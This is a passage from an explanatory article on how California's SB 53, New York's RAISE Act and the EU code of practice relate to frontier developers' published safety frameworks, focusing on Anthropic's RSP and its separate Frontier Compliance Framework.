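Some promises are now harder to withdraw because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to have a framework and comply with it. According to GovAI, Anthropic's RSP and the policies that followed it served as a foundation for both laws and for the European Union's rules.

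But these laws mostly let companies decide what their frameworks contain. Neither state sets the level of biological or hacking ability at which a developer must stop. Under the California law, a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic already publishes its revisions and its reasons, so such a rule would probably not have prevented any of the changes described above. It would have made it riskier to ignore the old wording before changing it, as Greenblatt suspected Anthropic of doing in May 2025.

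Anthropic handles its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so its RSP remains voluntary. If the company broke a promise that appeared only in the RSP, it would probably not have violated its duty to follow its legal framework. It can therefore set more ambitious goals in the RSP without risking a fine for each one it misses. However, a regulator would not enforce the RSP, which is the best-known policy in the industry.

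As written, the EU's code of practice goes further. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to continue developing or selling a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. One participant in the discussion of version 3.0 asked how this differed from the strict regulation that Karnofsky said had never come close to passing. The main difference is that the company itself decides what is acceptable, usually with methods much like those in its own policy. A regulator can challenge that judgement, but it would have to argue about the same ambiguous tests that led Anthropic to give up its fixed lines.
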